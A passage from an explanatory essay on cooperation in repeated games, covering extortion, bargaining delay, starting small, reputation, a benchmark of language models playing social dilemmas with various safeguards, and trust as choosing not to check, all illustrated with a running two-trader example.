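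If Rose follows grim trigger instead, she stops trading the first time Bill's cap fails to arrive, and both get 1 a month from then on. Two extortionists who meet also end up with 1 each. Even a partner who has begun to give in has some power, because each cap Rose withholds lowers her payoff by 0.8 on average and Bill's by 2.4.

In *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski paired people with extortionate or generous programs. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs, because people refused to cooperate fully with an extortionist even though this lowered their own earnings too.

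People's resistance to extortion may depend on who is extorting them. Wang and colleagues (2016) found that extortion earned more than generosity in longer games where people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the people facing an extortionate program eventually cooperated with it. People may see little point in getting angry at unfair treatment when they know the other side can't feel ashamed or change its mind.

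### A long future makes bargaining harder

A credible threat can enforce an unequal deal as well as a fair one, so the two sides still have to agree on which deal to enforce. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that a long future makes agreeing harder. In his model, there are two possible agreements, and each government first holds out for the one it prefers. Once one of them concedes, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under grim trigger.

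Suppose Bill and Rose can choose only between the lopsided trade that gives him 3.5 a month and her 1.5, and the same trade with the roles reversed. At a δ of 0.9, the threat of permanent defection can enforce either. Until one of them accepts the smaller share, they don't trade and each gets 1 a month.

By waiting another month, Rose forgoes the extra 0.5 that she would get by accepting the worse deal. But if Bill gives way first, she gains 2 a month for as long as the trade lasts. In the equilibrium where both hold out, each gives way at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding and waiting. Fearon treats time as continuous, with the future losing value at a rate r. With these payoffs, his reasoning gives

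expected delay = 2/r.

This is about 9 months at a δ of 0.8, 19 months at 0.9 and 199 months at 0.99. Traders who value the future more place a higher value on the better deal and mind waiting for it less. On average each gets the equivalent of 1.5 a month over the whole period, no more than if they had conceded on the first day.

A negotiator who will accept anything avoids delay but has to take the other side's terms. In Schelling's account of bargaining, refusing to concede wins better terms if the other side gives way. If both sides refuse, they lose the benefits of the relationship.

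The result depends on there being few possible deals. Bill and Rose could agree to exchange caps every month and get 3 each. Fearon acknowledges that most issues allow many compromises, but points out that a government may find it hard to win agreement at home for each new offer. He also notes that governments have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal nobody could enforce. Serious negotiations therefore tend to happen where enforcement is possible, which can make bargaining look like the main obstacle to cooperation. He thinks his argument may explain the early Cold War arms race better than theories in which a long future only helps cooperation.

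### Starting small

When Rose is unsure of Bill, she can limit her risk by trading something less valuable first. In *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), Joel Watson studied partners who begin at low stakes and raise them over time. He found that trustworthy partners can build up to full cooperation no matter how pessimistic they are at first, if they start small enough.

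Suppose the traders begin with goods worth a tenth as much as the caps and increase the value by half each month, so they are trading caps by the seventh month. If Bill is impatient and cheats at the first opportunity, Rose loses 0.1 instead of 1. If he is honest and δ is 0.9, the gradual trade is worth 13.5 more to her than no trade, compared with 20 for trading caps from the start.

By the belief threshold, Rose should risk a cap only if she thinks the chance that Bill is honest is at least about 6 per cent. With the gradual start, she needs less than 1 per cent. But if he is honest, she gains less by starting gradually, so once she thinks the chance is above about 12 per cent, she does better to trade caps at once.

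The stakes must also rise slowly enough that a cheat won't wait for a bigger prize. At stakes s, a cheat gains 3s over no trade by cheating now. If he cooperates this month and cheats next month at stakes s′, he gains 2s now and 3s′ later. He therefore cheats now if

3s ≥ 2s + 3δs′, or s′/s ≤ 1/(3δ).

The stakes can rise by up to two-thirds a month if a cheat's δ is 0.2, but by only 11 per cent a month if it is 0.3. Raising them faster attracts cheats who behave well until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile.

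Starting small also helps when a cheat can leave and find a new partner who knows nothing about his past. Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray analysed this problem in *Cooperation in Community Interaction without Information Flows* (1996). Suppose Bill can always find another honest trader. If strangers trade caps right away, cheating Rose and then trading honestly with someone else is worth 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21 more than no trade, while staying with her is worth 20. If every new partnership has to begin with the slow start, leaving is worth only 3 + 0.9 × 13.5 ≈ 15, so he stays.

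Two honest newcomers would both gain by skipping the slow start, which could undo its deterrent effect. In Ghosh and Ray's model, they don't skip it because some people care only about the present, which gives strangers good reason to be cautious. One small trade is enough to expose such a person. If Rose tests Bill with a trade of almost no value, she gives up a month's gain of 2 if he is honest and avoids a loss of 1 if he isn't, so the test is worthwhile if the chance that he is honest is below one in three.

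### A useful doubt

Doubt about the other side can also support cooperation. If a trade has a known last month and each trader is certain that the other is purely calculating, backward induction leads both to defect from the start. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that a small doubt about this can change the result. They considered a player who might be committed to tit for tat, but the arithmetic is simpler with grim trigger.

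Suppose Rose thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Bill is bound to follow grim trigger, and that otherwise he is calculating. Nobody has defected yet, n months remain, and neither trader discounts the future. If Bill is bound, Rose gets 3(n − 1) + 4 by cooperating until the last month and defecting then, and 4 + (n − 1) by defecting now, so cooperating until the last month earns her 2(n − 1) more.

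If Bill is calculating, the worst he can do to her is to send his cap this month and keep it next month. She would then get 2 less than if she had defected first. She therefore cooperates if

0.05 × 2(n − 1) > 0.95 × 2,

which means whenever more than 20 months remain. A calculating Bill can foresee this. By cheating now he would get 4 this month and 1 next month, but by waiting a month to cheat he gets 3 and then 4. He therefore behaves like a grim-trigger player as long as Rose will still be cooperating the following month. In a trade of 100 months, both cooperate for at least the first 79. In a trade of 1,000 months, they do so for at least the first 979.

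Kreps and colleagues proved the general version, in which the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the game's length. This fits how people play long games with a known end, where they cooperate until the last few rounds.

Bill's reputation has to be for conditional cooperation. If Rose thought there was a 5 per cent chance that Bill always cooperated, and that otherwise he was calculating, she would keep her cap every month, because she would have nothing to lose by it.

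### Comparing safeguards

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several safeguards by having six language models from 2024 and 2025 play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points. In some versions the models met the same partner repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round. In others they changed partners but could see each new partner's record. The models could also delegate their moves to a mediator or sign contracts that tied payments to each player's actions.

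In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that scored best.

| Safeguard | Average score | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation: partner's own record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation: also the records of past partners | 0.23 | not tested |
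| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, full reputation, mediation and contracts, using strategies like grim trigger. But the scores differed widely, so the proof is a poor guide to what players will actually do. Reputation worked poorly because the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

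Without a safeguard, GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the other five nearly always defected. GPT-4o scored −0.13, which is worse than if everyone had defected. When users could switch models, they abandoned it.

### What trust saves

So far Bill has been able to see without effort whether Rose has cooperated. In practice checking takes time, as when a buyer has to find out whether goods are genuine. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that trust saves people this effort. It defines trust as choosing not to check, which separates trust from cooperation.

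Perret and colleagues' trusting strategy begins as tit for tat and checks the partner's move every round. Once the partner's verified cooperative moves outnumber the defections by a set margin, it cooperates and checks only occasionally. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit for tat for good. They also include an exploiter that cooperates until the other side starts to trust it, and then always defects.

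In one example, the game lasts 50 rounds, trust begins after three cooperative moves, and the trusting player then checks a quarter of the time. Each player earns 1 point per round of mutual cooperation and loses 0.25 points per check. With an honest partner, the trusting player makes about 15 checks instead of 50 and saves almost 9 points. Against the exploiter, the trusting player takes an average of four rounds to discover the betrayal and scores about 2 points less than tit for tat. If every partner is either honest or an exploiter, the trusting player does better on average than tit for tat unless more than about four in five partners are exploiters.

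Perret and colleagues simulated populations in which people copied successful strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust was the most common strategy when checking costs were intermediate, and adding the trusting and exploiting strategies increased cooperation overall. Players who always cooperated almost disappeared. When checking costs were high, always defecting became the most common strategy.

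Trust helped most when players made mistakes in 2 or 3 per cent of their moves, since a player who isn't checking doesn't retaliate against an accident. But reducing the checks from 25 to 4 per cent of rounds lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Trust therefore helps when players check less often on a partner who has earned it, but still often enough to catch a betrayal.

### Kindness that seems to have prospered

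Some groups have come close to cooperating unconditionally and done well. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander asks on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, how the early Christians managed it. They gave to the pagan poor as well as their own and risked their lives to nurse pagans during a plague. The emperor Julian, who opposed them, complained that they supported people whom pagan priests had neglected. Despite helping outsiders, Christianity outgrew rival cults whose members helped only each other.

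Alexander offers several explanations, which he calls weak. Kindness to outsiders may attract converts. Very demanding rules may discourage everyone except unusually trustworthy people. A group that accepts free riders also saves the effort of identifying them. In the first two cases, the movement can benefit even if members lose by being kind, so its growth doesn't show that kindness benefited each member.

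Other groups fared worse. The Quakers founded Pennsylvania on pacifist principles, made repeated compromises with the British Crown, and resigned from government in 1755 rather than fight a war. The Cathars, a medieval Christian sect, were "very thoroughly killed off". A handful of cases can't show how often unconditional kindness succeeds, especially since groups destroyed early because of it may have left few records. Alexander usually sides with the pragmatists when his own movements debate how open to be.

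His explanations also require an audience, or at least a group that others can join. If Bill lets Rose keep his caps and nobody else hears of it, his generosity won't attract honest traders to replace her.
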